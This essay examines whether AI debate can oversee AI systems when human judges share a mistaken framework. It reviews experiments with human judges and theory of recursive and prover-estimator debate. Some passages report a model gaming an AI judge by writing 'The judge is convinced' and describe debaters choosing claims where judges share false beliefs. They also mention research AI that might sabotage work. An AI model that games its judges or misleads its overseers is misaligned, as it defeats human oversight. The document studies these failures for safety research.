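*Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* describes similar results for the Wason selection task, a puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. In one study, about 9 percent of people solved it alone and 70 percent in groups. Most people underestimate such gains, and in six studies Mercier, Trouche and colleagues found that even specialists do (*Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*).

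### What makes an answer demonstrable

Truth wins in these groups because the correct answer is *demonstrable*, meaning that someone who has it can show the others that it is right. The psychologists Laughlin and Ellis set out four conditions for this in 1986:

1. The group agrees on a system of concepts for solving the problem.
2. The system and the available information are enough to solve it.
3. Members who can't solve the problem know enough to recognize a correct solution.
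4. A member with the correct answer has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

The Linda problem meets all four conditions, since everyone already accepts that she is either married or not. Someone who changes their mind about it is correcting a mistake by their own standards, so their belief changes within a framework. The remedy case fails the first condition because the judge and the correct debater disagree about what would show that a treatment works. *The potential for effective reasoning guides children’s preference for small group discussion* also links "truth wins" to a shared conceptual system.

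When people lack a concept they need, argument can even lead them away from the truth. Trouche and colleagues discuss an experiment in which 13-year-olds did worse on a physics problem after talking it over. The problem required them to distinguish ordinary speed from angular speed, which is how fast something turns. Without that distinction, there were sensible reasons for the wrong answer, and those reasons may have persuaded the group. A skilled debater could similarly mislead a judge who doesn't know that back pain often eases by itself.

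Arguing for the correct answer may also fail to persuade if nobody can explain what is wrong with the alternative. In one problem, a collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. The profit is €20, but many people say €10 because they count the second purchase as a loss of €10. Of 13 groups of 10-year-olds in which at least one child knew the answer, only 8 adopted it. Trouche and colleagues suspect that the children who knew the answer could do the sum but could not explain the others' mistake.

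Many important questions depend on whom to trust, and it is hard to show others that a source is trustworthy. In *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs* (Mercier and colleagues, 2019), most participants adopted an expert's answer after seeing for themselves that the expert was reliable. When they tried to pass the answer on, only a minority mentioned the expert's reliability, and people who only read about that reliability were less willing to defer to the expert. The remedy judge is in a similar position to these readers and has to rely on someone else's account of why trials are trustworthy.

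Practical questions, like puzzles, can have demonstrable answers. In a task about stabilizing the climate in *Correct Me if I'm Wrong*, 75 percent of groups answered correctly, compared with 38 percent of individuals. This suggests that debate could also work well on practical questions, provided the judge already accepts the principles needed to answer them.

### Does an opponent restore the advantage?

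Adding an opponent favors the truth only if rebuttals weaken false arguments more than true ones. Suppose the correct case and the incorrect case would each triple the odds in its own favor if the judge heard it alone. If the judge hears both and neither debater can weaken the other's case, the two cancel out and the judge ends where they began.

Some evidence suggests that correct arguments persuade more than incorrect ones. In the story experiments by Michael and colleagues, judges who began undecided were more accurate with two debaters than with one consultant. In the conspiracy experiments, a second AI rebutted the false claims that the first had made for a theory. In the first of these experiments, belief in the theory then fell by 19 points, ending about 6 points below where it had started. In the fourth, the same kind of correction did not undo the effect of arguing *against* a theory.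 But the researchers had also told people who heard the case for a theory that the AI had probably misled them. A debate provides the rebuttal without that warning, since nobody can tell the judge which side is wrong.

An opponent is probably most useful against paltering, which is misleading people with true statements, because it can supply the context those statements leave out. Hugo Mercier also argues that people evaluate other people's arguments better than they produce their own, so their reasoning improves when they have opposing arguments to evaluate, as a debate judge does.

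However, group discussion works best when people disagree but share an incentive to get the answer right, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation*. Its success may depend on that shared incentive, which debate lacks. A student who realizes that Linda's marital status doesn't matter can say so and join the other side, but a debater rewarded for winning has no reason to concede and will look for another way to persuade the judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that style unrelated to correctness shifted human verdicts by 8.6 percentage points, even though an opponent could reply.

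Correct arguments can also have a real advantage that is too small to change the verdict. Suppose that, after rebuttal, the incorrect case has no effect on the judge, while the correct case still doubles the odds in its favor. A judge who began at 50/50 ends at 2 to 1 for the correct side and votes for it. The remedy judge began at 4 to 1 for the remedy, ends at 2 to 1 for it, and still votes for the wrong side. The correct debater needs arguments that still shift the odds more than fourfold after the opponent has replied to win that judge's vote.

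## Debate experiments with judges who start from opposed beliefs

Unlike the remedy judge, most people who have judged AI debates in experiments started with no opinion. Two later projects recorded judges' beliefs before the debate. One used claims about COVID-19 and climate change, and the other used technologies that few people know much about. In both, judges became more accurate on average but still gave many wrong answers.

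### Early experiments on judges who lacked information

In 2022 Alicia Parrish and others tested whether short debates could help people answer questions about a story. Each debate lasted one or two turns, and the judges could skim the story under a time limit. The debates did not make the judges more accurate. Michael and colleagues, from the same research group, got better results a year later with longer debates and judges who could not see the story. Two of the researchers judged 36 of the debates and got every one right. They concluded that more careful judges could have avoided many of the errors in debates, but not those in consultancy.

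*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* describes a similar test with AI debaters. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time after reading a debate, compared with 60 percent without one. Judges became more accurate when researchers made debaters more persuasive, but less accurate when they made consultants more persuasive. This is encouraging for debate because training debaters to win makes them more persuasive. Judges' confidence also tracked their accuracy better with debate than with consultancy.

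In these experiments the debaters had read a text that the judge had not. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* also covered tasks without this gap, using AI judges. According to Carro and colleagues, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly on those tasks. They also cite 2026 work by Elasky and others, who found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

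When a debate is about a story, the judge and both debaters agree that the text settles the question, so careful reading may be enough to judge it well. But the judge in the remedy example could read every word carefully and still discount the trials.

### Skeptics and claims about COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and others recruited people with either mainstream or skeptical beliefs about COVID-19, including where the virus came from and whether vaccines and masks work. Each person judged several factual claims with the help of either a debate or a consultant. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultants, and had no information about the judge's beliefs.

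In the first version of the study, which covered only COVID-19, skeptical judges assessed 62.0 percent of claims correctly before a debate and 69.0 percent after it. Their accuracy was 4.7 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance. For mainstream judges, debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points.

Skeptical judges may have gained less from debate because a single consultant misled them less often, rather than because they resist good arguments. They were right about 64 percent of the time with a consultant. If the two groups were about the same size, mainstream judges were right only about 56 percent of the time with a consultant and 71 percent with a debate. People who distrust official accounts of the pandemic may also be slower to trust an AI system, although the experiment did not test this.

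Even the difference between the groups is uncertain. The researchers compared the odds of a correct verdict for mainstream judges with the odds for skeptics:

| | Mainstream judges' odds divided by skeptics' odds | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.70 | 0.42 to 1.10 |
| Debate | 1.10 | 0.71 to 1.71 |
| Change from consultancy to debate | 1.55 times | 0.87 to 2.74 times |

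A value of 1 in the last row would mean that switching from consultancy to debate helped both groups equally. The interval includes 1, so the experiment does not show whether debate helps mainstream judges more than skeptical ones.

The final version, published at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025, adds claims about climate change. Debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two subjects. The advantage on COVID-19 claims averaged about 10 points, so the 4-point advantage must be on climate claims. Debate still helped there, but apparently less than half as much.

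#### How often skepticism pointed the wrong way

Skeptical judges were right about most of the claims before they read anything. Someone can doubt that masks work and still know a lot about how the virus spreads. For such a person, many of the claims would not test whether argument can overcome a framework, because their framework did not favor the wrong answer.

Skeptical judges at first got 38 of every 100 claims wrong, and those claims matter most here. After the debates, they got 31 of every 100 wrong, about a fifth fewer. Debate must have corrected at least 7 of the 38 mistakes, and more if some judges also switched from correct answers to wrong ones. Rahman and others report that debate reduced such harmful switches.

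We also can't tell what kind of reason changed a skeptic's mind. One person might doubt that masks work because they think the best trials found little benefit, and another because they distrust anything a health agency recommends. The first could accept a better trial without changing their standards, while the second is more like the remedy judge. Both would have been in the skeptical group, because the researchers grouped people by what they believed and not by what they counted as evidence.

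#### What the debaters argued

Rahman and others also used two AI models to identify the persuasion strategies in each exchange. The most common strategy was presenting conflicting evidence. Both models found it in 67 percent of debates, compared with 43 to 56 percent of consultancies. Emotional appeals and personal stories were rare. Consultants arguing for a wrong answer encouraged critical thinking slightly more often than those arguing for a right one (20 to 23 percent of claims against 15 percent), so encouraging critical thinking does not show that a consultant is honest.

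Debaters pointed out inconsistencies or fallacies much less often, in only 7 or 8 percent of debates. They could not look for contradictions in a particular judge's beliefs because they did not know what the judge believed. They mostly supplied more evidence, which works on a judge who accepts the usual kinds of evidence. The experiment therefore shows little about how well a debater could do by starting from premises the skeptic already accepts.

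### Beliefs about unfamiliar technologies

Carro and colleagues tested whether debate could correct people who began with the wrong general belief about a topic. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things). For each topic they wrote a true and a false general statement, along with ten pairs of more specific statements, such as a pair about whether mirror life raises safety concerns.

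A single-judge debate had these steps:

1. The judge answered a question about the general topic. The researchers called judges with the true general belief "grounded" and those with the false one "erroneous," and aimed for similar numbers of each.
2. The judge chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.
3. The judge read a debate in which one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the true specific statement and another defended the false one.
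4. The judge chose again and gave a new confidence rating.

Each person judged only one debate, so what they learned from one couldn't affect their verdict on another. The debaters wrote their statements at the same time, because earlier work had found that judges could favor whoever spoke second. Carro and colleagues also told each debater to argue in line with the matching general statement. Otherwise the two copies of Claude, trained to be truthful, might have made the same case in different words.

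In another condition, judges questioned a consultant instead. The table shows judges' accuracy before and after each kind of exchange. Two of the groups later discussed the claim with other judges, but the table's figures are from before those discussions. Group sizes are inferred from the reported percentages.

| What the judges did | Judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
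| Questioned a consultant | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |

For the 92 people who judged alone, the gain with debate was statistically significant, and the small decline with consultancy was not. But this debate group started unusually low, at 41 percent accuracy. If the debate had only confused its members and they had guessed at random, their accuracy would still have risen to about 50 percent. Their final accuracy of 57.6 percent is also not clearly better than guessing, since about one in six groups of 92 people guessing at random would end up at least that far from 50 percent.

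The other two groups give better evidence that debate helped. Among all 324 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 48.5 to 58.6 percent. Guessing would very rarely produce a result that high in a group this large, even after accounting for people in the same discussion group reading the same debate. The effect looks real but is probably closer to 10 points than 16.

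The evidence that debate works better than consultancy is weaker. Final accuracy was about 10 points higher after debate than after consultancy, but with only 80 people in the consultancy group, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in nine. Comparing changes in accuracy is fairer because it accounts for where each group started, and it favors debate more. Accuracy rose by 10 points with debate and fell by 2.5 points with consultancy.

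#### The judges who began with the wrong answer

Of the 92 people who judged alone, 54 began with the wrong answer and 39 ended with it, so at least 15 of the 54 (28 percent) moved to the correct answer. That number would be 20 if debate also led five people to abandon a correct answer.

In the combined group of 324, wrong answers fell from 167 to 134, a drop of about a fifth. That is close to the figure for the COVID-19 skeptics, although the two experiments used different claims and debaters. This group also includes people who started with the correct general belief. Both results suggest that a short debate corrects a substantial minority of mistakes.

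The mistakes also differed in kind. Few people have thought about mirror life, so many "erroneous" judges had probably just picked the more plausible of two statements a few minutes earlier. They were wrong about a fact but had no reason to distrust the kind of evidence that would correct them. Many COVID-19 skeptics, by contrast, had been defending their views for years. Carro and colleagues avoided subjects like COVID-19 because they wanted to imitate oversight of an AI system on questions outside the judge's expertise. Their experiment is therefore a good test of debate with uninformed judges but a weak test of debate with judges like ours.

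### Mistakes that judges were sure of

Debate may correct judges more easily when they are less sure of their initial beliefs. Carro and colleagues used several cutoffs to divide judges by their confidence before the debate. The less confident judges gained more at every cutoff, by 3.8 to 4.6 percentage points, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Even a reliable difference would be hard to interpret, because each group included judges who started out right and judges who started out wrong. Suppose debate corrects 30 percent of wrong answers and never changes a right one. A group that starts at 40 percent correct will gain 18 percentage points, while one that starts at 60 percent will gain 12. If confident judges are right more often, they will gain less even when their mistakes are just as easy to correct. An experimenter would have to compare confident and unconfident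 judges who began with the same wrong answer.

Confidence after the debate was more informative:

| Verdicts kept | Share correct |
|---|---|
| All | 61.3% |
| Confidence of 75 or more | 74.0% |
| Confidence of 85 or more | 75.0% |

Someone training an AI system could use this by discarding the verdicts that judges were unsure of. But only 27.6 percent of verdicts had a confidence of 85 or more, so a cutoff of 85 would discard almost three-quarters of the data, and a quarter of the remaining verdicts would still be wrong. Raising the cutoff from 75 to 85 barely improved accuracy.

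The remaining errors are a particular problem if they come from a shared framework. The remedy judge and other judges who distrust trials might finish a debate both wrong and very confident. Keeping only confident verdicts would then make their mistake more common in the training data, because it would exclude the judges who had begun to doubt it.

### A related question the debate did not cover

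In one test by Carro and colleagues, 89 people read a debate about one claim and then judged a different claim on the same topic, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. Before the debate, 50.6 percent of them were right about the first claim, and afterward 58.4 percent were right about the second.

These figures come from different questions, so they are not a before-and-after comparison. Some of the second claims may have been easier. Carro and colleagues therefore compared the final figure with the 50 percent expected from guessing and found no significant difference. Their 95 percent confidence interval runs from 49 to 67 percent, so the debates could have had no effect on the second claim or quite a large one.

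They nonetheless suggest that the benefit of debate carried over, because judges were about as accurate on the related claim as other judges were on the claim they had read about. The two accuracy rates differ by less than a point, but the confidence interval for that difference runs from 15 points in one direction to about 13 in the other, and guessing would also have given a result well within that range. If the true rate is 58.4 percent, an experiment would need roughly 275 judges, about three times as many as took part, to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing it from guessing.

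Even a larger experiment of the same kind could not show a change of framework, because the first debate may contain the answer to the second question. A judge who learns that airlines flew passengers on supersonic planes in the 1970s can work out that an accident in 2000 probably involved a commercial flight, using a new fact but the same standards as before. This is more likely when debaters always argue in line with the general statement, because they keep supplying facts that apply across the topic.

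### Accepting a correction and staying a skeptic

A person can be completely persuaded about one claim and remain almost as skeptical about the next. Suppose a judge thinks there is only a 5 percent chance that a health agency is trustworthy. In the judge's view, a trustworthy agency's claims would be true 95 percent of the time and an untrustworthy agency's 40 percent of the time. The judge's probability that any particular claim by the agency is true is then:

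0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.43

So the judge leans against the agency on every claim. Now suppose a debater proves one of the agency's claims with evidence the judge can check personally. The judge's probability for that claim rises from 0.43 to 1. A true claim is more likely to come from a trustworthy agency, so by Bayes' rule the judge's trust also rises:

0.05 × 0.95 / 0.43 = 0.11

With this much trust, the judge gives the agency's next claim a probability of only 0.46. The debater has won the first debate completely, but would start the next one with a judge who thinks a true claim is slightly more likely to be false. Untrustworthy agencies also say many true things, so the judge can doubt the next claim without being stubborn or inconsistent.

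A second claim proved in the same way would raise the judge's probability for a third claim to 0.53, just enough to change which side they favor. This fits Lugg's expectation that repeated argument can build common ground where one exchange cannot. But debaters rarely prove a claim so completely in real debates. The judge may also suspect that someone chose claims on which the agency happened to be right, which would make each proven claim weaker evidence.

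Some skeptics would not change their trust in the agency. A judge might decide that the agency was right about masks only because independent engineers had tested them, and credit only the engineers.

In their experiments, Carro and colleagues limited each debater to 300 words, which left little room for building trust one example at a time.

### The experiment that is missing

To find out whether debate can change a framework, an experimenter would have to measure the framework itself, by asking judges how much weight they give to a kind of evidence both before and after a debate. The herbal remedy suggests how such an experiment could work:

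1. **Measure each judge's standards.** The experimenter describes several imaginary treatments. For each, judges say how likely it is to work, read that a trial found no effect, and answer again. Other versions replace the trial with reports from friends.
2. **Choose judges by their standards.** Half give trials a lot of weight and half give them very little. Their opinions about herbal remedies are recorded separately.
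3. **Assign debates at random.** Some judges read a debate about a remedy whose effects are known, and some question a consultant about it. A control group reads a debate about something unrelated, such as a historical date.
4. **Vary the evidence.** In half of the remedy debates, the correct debater may cite only trials and arguments for trusting them. In the other half, the debater may use anything, including the judge's own pain diary.
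5. **Measure standards again.** Judges give a verdict on the remedy, and then assess a new trial of an unrelated treatment. They do this on the same day and again a month later.

The answers in the first and last steps can be used to separate a change in belief from a change in standards. Suppose a judge initially thinks a knee supplement has a 60 percent chance of working and trusts trials with probability 0.1. With the probabilities used earlier for the two remedy judges, a trial that found no effect would lower the judge's estimate to 58 percent. If a debate had first raised their trust to 0.5, the same trial would lower it from 60 to 45 percent. If the debate had only made them more doubtful about supplements, they might start at 50 percent and fall to 48, because they would still give trials little weight.

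Different patterns of results would point to different changes:

| Result among judges who distrust trials | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| They reject the remedy only when the debater can use personal experience. | The debater found evidence that fits their existing standards. |
| They reject the remedy after hearing only about trials, but give the new trial little weight. | They conceded one claim and kept their standards. |
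| They reject the remedy and give the new trial more weight, both at once and a month later. | Their standards changed. |
| They keep their verdict but give the new trial more weight. | Their standards began to change, but not enough to overcome their belief in the remedy. |

An experimenter who looked only at verdicts would miss the last pattern. It could be the most useful one for training, because later debates would start from a better position.

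The control group matters because judges may guess what the experimenter hopes to find. Someone who has just read a defense of clinical trials could give the next trial more weight just to seem reasonable. Waiting a month before questioning the judges would help, especially if the questions seemed to come from a different research team. Asking about sources as well as studies would also help. Psychologists have measured trust in climate scientists by asking people to imagine that 50, 75, 90, 97 or 99 percent of them agree that humans are changing the climate. People then rate how skilled and how biased the scientists on each side are. A judge who dismisses agreement among experts as bias would give quite different answers from one who treats it as evidence.

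Some debates should concern cases in which personal reports were right and an early trial was wrong, because trusting trials more is not always an improvement. A small trial can miss a rare side effect that several patients noticed. In these debates, the standards of judges who rely heavily on trials would favor the wrong answer. If debate moved every judge toward trials in every case, it would replace one fixed habit with another. A judge who had learned something more useful would give trials more weight when the treatment's effects are hard to notice in a single patient, and less when the trial was too small to detect them.

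The researchers would also need some debates in which the debater defending the wrong answer tries to weaken a judge's justified trust in trials, since a debate that can raise trust in good evidence may also be able to lower it.

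## What shared errors among judges do to debate's guarantees

Researchers have proved mathematically that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win even when the full argument is far too long for anyone to check. One assumption is that people answer short, simple questions reliably. This assumption fails if judges share a framework that favors the wrong answer to such a question, and adding more judges does not fix the problem.

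### Splitting a claim until a person can judge it

Most of this theory concerns recursive debate. One debater, usually called Alice, splits a claim into smaller claims that together support it. The other, Bob, challenges one of the smaller claims, which Alice then splits in the same way. They continue until they reach a claim that a person can judge directly.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. Alice writes a large change to a program, and Bob says that one function returns the wrong value. Alice traces the function to show that the value is right. Bob then disputes a single step, which relies on a library written by someone else. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the company runs a different version. A judge can check the version number in a minute without understanding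 the rest of the program.

This saves a lot of work. If Alice splits every claim into ten, six rounds are enough to reach any one of a million small claims, and the judge rules only on that one.

In the mathematical version, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat human judgment as an oracle that a procedure can query for an answer in one step. They define the correct answer to the whole question as the one that a complete check, using human answers where needed, would give. The theorems therefore show that a short debate can match a much longer process of human judgment. If people would answer one of the questions in that process wrongly, the process can go wrong too, and a successful debate will reproduce the mistake.

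### How a framework affects the last step

Suppose Alice and Bob hold a recursive debate about the herbal remedy:

1. Alice claims that the remedy does not relieve back pain.
2. One of her supporting claims is that patients in a trial did no better with the remedy than with a dummy pill. Bob challenges it.
3. Alice quotes the results. Average pain fell from 6 to 4 on a ten-point scale in both groups.
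4. Bob accepts these figures but denies that they show the remedy failed to work.

The judge now has a small question and all the figures, and still sides with Bob. The patients who took the remedy felt better, and this judge takes "works" to mean that. Alice could have avoided the misunderstanding by defining the word at the start. But a judge who accepts her definition may still think trials are the wrong way to find out whether a treatment works. Splitting the claim again would not help, because the judge has not overlooked any detail.

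The framework can also affect how the small claims combine. In the formal models, a fixed plan determines what follows from the human answers, and neither debater can dispute it. In ordinary arguments, people often agree on the small claims but disagree about what follows from them.

### Nine judges with a belief in common

An obvious response to an unreliable judge is to ask several and go with the majority. Suppose nine judges are each right 80 percent of the time, and one judge's mistakes tell us nothing about another's. The majority is right if at least five of them are:

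P(majority right) = sum over *k* from 5 to 9 of C(9, *k*) × 0.8^*k* × 0.2^(9 − *k*) ≈ 0.98

Here C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* judges are right.

Now suppose the judges share a false belief that affects one claim in five. Each judge is right 97.5 percent of the time on the other claims but only 10 percent of the time on the affected ones. Each judge's overall accuracy is still 0.8 × 0.975 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.80.

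| | Independent errors | Shared belief |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, all claims | 80% | 80% |
| Majority of nine, all claims | 98% | 80% |
| One judge, affected claims | Not applicable | 10% |
| Majority of nine, affected claims | Not applicable | 0.1% |
| Unanimous verdicts that are wrong | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 | 11% |

The panel is almost perfect on the unaffected claims and almost always wrong on the affected ones, where voting lowers accuracy by overruling the occasional judge who sees the mistake. Unanimity doesn't reliably show that a verdict is right, since about one unanimous verdict in nine is wrong. An experimenter who measured only the judges' average accuracy could not tell the two panels apart.

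The shared belief need not concern the subject of the debate. Recchia and colleagues found that people who researched an AI system's answers online became more confident in those answers, even the wrong ones. In Liu and colleagues' detective debates, judges identified the culprit 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41 percent when it spoke second. If nine such judges read each debate and otherwise made independent errors, the majority would be right about 79 percent of the time when that side spoke first and 29 percent when it spoke second. Averaged over the two orders, accuracy would rise only from 52 percent for a single judge to 54 percent for the majority.

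Speaking order may not have caused that difference. The side accusing the culprit always went first in the same two stories and second in the other two, so the two where it went first may have been easier. Either way, a panel's members would share the problem, since they would all read the same story in the same order.

### Debaters choose which claims to contest

The 80 percent figure is not a fair guide because debaters choose which claims their debates end on, so those claims are not a random sample.

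Suppose Alice is right and her argument consists of ten true claims, all of them necessary. For each claim, there is a 20 percent chance that the nine judges share a false belief about it. The probability that they share a false belief about at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 0.89. If Bob can recognize such a claim, he challenges it and nearly always wins. A panel that judges 80 percent of claims correctly would then reject about 89 percent of Alice's correct arguments. Even if the judges shared false beliefs about only 2 percent of claims, Bob would find one to challenge in about 18 percent of her correct arguments.

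Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata call for solutions to this kind of problem in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026). Bob does not need to understand why the judges are wrong, because training rewards any choice that wins. Kenton and colleagues saw a crude version of this when they trained a model against an AI judge without an opponent. The model began adding remarks such as "The judge is convinced." Training with an opponent reduced the exploitation. With a weaker judge, letting the solver answer the critic brought accuracy nearly back to the level reached with the stronger judge.

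An opponent can therefore make up for some of a judge's weakness, at least in mathematics, where everyone accepts the same standards. It is less clear what an opponent could say to the remedy judge, who would still agree with Bob's argument after Alice explained why he chose it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises a similar concern about AI systems that do safety research, arguing that optimization concentrates their mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

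UK AISI distinguishes between people's error rate on the questions they normally receive and their error rate on the questions where trained debaters end their debates. People might do well on the first set and badly on the second, because the debaters could concentrate on strange questions that rarely come up otherwise. Researchers can collect the second set by running the trained debaters, but they still have to find out whether people answer those questions correctly.

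Some guarantees limit the errors in each check instead of relying on averages. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) uses two error rates for every round, how often a check passes a false claim and how often a person carries out the check incorrectly. Whoever applies the method must supply both. If the debaters choose the claims, these should be the error rates for the claims people find most misleading. For the nine judges above, a safe limit on one judge's error rate would be 90 percent rather than 20, and a limit of 90 percent is too high to guarantee anything useful.

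### Arguments that survive some wrong answers

UK AISI proposes letting Bob overwrite the human judge's answers to a small share of questions, such as 1 percent, so that Alice cannot rely on every answer being right. Alice can then win only with an argument that holds up whichever answers Bob changes.

Suppose Alice has two cases against the remedy, one based on trials and one on the judge's pain diary. Bob can overwrite the answers about trials, but the diary may still be enough to support her case. Under the rule, Alice would have more reason to use arguments that do not depend on a single kind of evidence, which would help if she cannot tell what the judge distrusts.

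The full list of questions on which Bob rejects the human answer would be far too long to write down, so UK AISI suggests saving a copy of Bob and asking it about one question at a time. Testing the copy on a random sample of questions would show whether it rejects too many human answers. This method doesn't settle which set of questions to sample from.

Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, asked how anyone could measure the share of wrong human answers without correct answers to compare them with. Dai also pointed out that a small share of all questions may include every question relevant to one debate. Questions about herbal remedies make up far less than 1 percent of what people ask, so Bob could overwrite the answers to all of them, and Alice would lose however good her case was.

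Geoffrey Irving, who wrote the proposal, replied that researchers can sometimes get better answers by giving more experts more time, and use those answers to estimate the error rate. They could also raise Bob's allowance until the system stops making progress, then lower it a little. Giving experts more time would reveal careless mistakes, but might not reveal a belief the experts share. The second method, which Irving acknowledged "isn't amazing," finds the largest allowance that leaves the system useful, which may be smaller than the number of mistakes people make.

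### When neither debater can find the flaw

A recursive debate can also fail when the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose Alice falsely claims that a particular 1,000-digit number is prime, meaning divisible only by 1 and itself. She splits the possible divisors into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains none. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number is not prime, so at least one of her claims must be false. But they can't tell from the test which one, and finding a divisor of a number that large may be infeasible for any computer.

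An obfuscated argument has a flaw that Bob cannot point to. The judge learns nothing from his failure, because Bob would find no flaw in a correct argument either. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that it arose naturally in early experiments.

A 2024 protocol by Brown-Cohen and others avoids the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument in a form people can judge. In the software example, she would have to document every piece of code fully enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. This requires much of the work that recursive debate was supposed to save.

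Prover-estimator debate keeps the splitting but changes Bob's job:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each of these a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks one probability and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They debate that claim in the same way, until they reach one that a person can judge.

With the 1,000 ranges, Bob can give each claim a probability of 0.999, assuming that one of them is false. Alice does not know where the divisor is either, so she cannot reliably pick out a wrong probability, and Bob wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can do this on average without much more computation than Alice uses.

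This protection can also make Alice lose with a correct argument. If the number really were prime, all 1,000 claims would be true, but each of Bob's probabilities would be too low by only 0.001. Alice cannot exploit so small an error, so she would lose and have to find another argument. Under the theorem, she is guaranteed a win only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims do not greatly affect the probability of the main one. An early version of the paper contained an error in the main theorem because it defined stability using the probability of one claim given others. The July 2026 version corrects this by using the probability of each claim on its own.

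*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) looks for a way to allow more delicate arguments. Its measure of sensitivity, ρ, is roughly the number of separate groups of smaller claims that could each overturn the conclusion. If ten claims must all be true, ρ is 10, because overturning any one of them overturns the conclusion. If only five of nine true claims are needed, Bob has to overturn five at once, and ρ is 1.8. When a debate splits claims *d* times, the protocol catches a wrong answer with probability 1/ρ^*d*. With three splits, that is 1 in 1,000 for the first argument and about 1 in 6 for the second. Checking delicate arguments therefore takes much more computation.

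An argument with low sensitivity also tolerates a few scattered mistakes by the judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend stability on similar grounds, saying that people should be suspicious of arguments that depend very precisely on many imprecise judgments. But if all nine claims concern clinical trials, a judge who distrusts trials may reject them all.

Prover-estimator debate deals with flaws that the debaters cannot find. In the case of the remedy judge, however, Alice knows exactly where the flaw in Bob's argument is, but the judge does not regard it as a mistake.

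### What a safety case has to assume

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. The idea is to train the system through debate to report its results honestly.

The sketch relied on a then-unpublished protocol and needed a stability assumption. It also assumes what Buhl and colleagues call "good human input," meaning that people, or models that imitate them, reward correct answers reliably enough across the questions they actually judge. This assumption allows for some mistakes, but high accuracy on a general test would not be enough to support it, because the test questions may differ from those that reach a judge.

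The assumption cannot cover value judgments, because it requires a correct answer for people to reward. Whether a research team's experiments were worth their risk to the public, for example, is partly a question of values, while whether the team left failed experiments out of its report is a question of fact. If training treated the majority view as correct, debaters would learn to appeal to the majority's values, and checking the facts later would not reveal the problem. A developer could restrict the safety case to factual questions, but would then need another way to handle decisions that depend on both facts and values.

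### Disagreements that do not split into checkable parts

In *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argues that real disagreements rarely have the structure that recursive debate needs. Alexander was writing about apps that map people's arguments, but the objection also applies to AI debate.

Alexander's main example is the claim that COVID-19 lockdowns hurt the economy. Even if everyone accepted this claim, it wouldn't be enough to conclude that lockdowns were bad. People would also need to know how large the damage was, what other harm lockdowns did and how much good they did, and they would need some way to weigh economic losses against lives. A person who objected to lockdowns on civil rights grounds might reject the whole calculation.

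Alexander also thinks that false facts and fallacies seldom decide an argument. Most people who have to give up a false fact carry on arguing on other grounds. The best explanation offered at a panel on why people disagree about AI risk was that they weigh theory and past experience differently, as the two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's project did.

Society Library's *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work*, a reply that Claude rewrote in Alexander's style, agrees that most argument-mapping projects fail. But it objects that Alexander judges argument maps by whether they can reconcile angry people online, and overlooks their other uses. AI debate doesn't have to reconcile anyone, and it needs only one path through an argument, not a complete map. Alexander also complains that argument maps treat uncertain conclusions as if they followed by strict logic. Prover-estimator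 debate addresses this because Bob, the estimator, gives each claim a probability.

Even with these replies, combining the parts remains difficult. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that debate has no good way to add up evidence when the pieces depend on one another. If ten trials of the remedy all used the same faulty questionnaire, a judge could correctly accept a claim about each trial and still be far too confident in the total. In the lockdown example, the judge could settle every factual claim and still have no agreed way to weigh the results. Debate might still be useful there if it settled the facts and left the weighing to people, but it could not deliver the single verdict that training needs.

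### Concepts the judge has not learned

*The limits of AI safety via debate* raises a different difficulty with a hypothetical debate about the video game Fortnite before a judge from the year 1800. The judge has never heard of computers or the internet and could hardly verify a claim about either, even if they wanted to believe it.

Its author later added a correction, saying the judge would not have to understand electricity fully to check the answer. The debaters only need to reach a disputed point that the judge can test. For example, if they disagree about whether two players can affect the same game from different rooms, the judge could press a button in one room and have a friend watch the screen in the other.

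That reply works when an observation can settle the dispute, whatever the judge thinks causes it. It works less well when the judge needs the missing concept to interpret the observation. For example, the remedy judge can't learn from a closer look at their own recovery that their back might have improved just as much without treatment. Alice can explain the idea, but Bob can offer a rival explanation that sounds equally natural.

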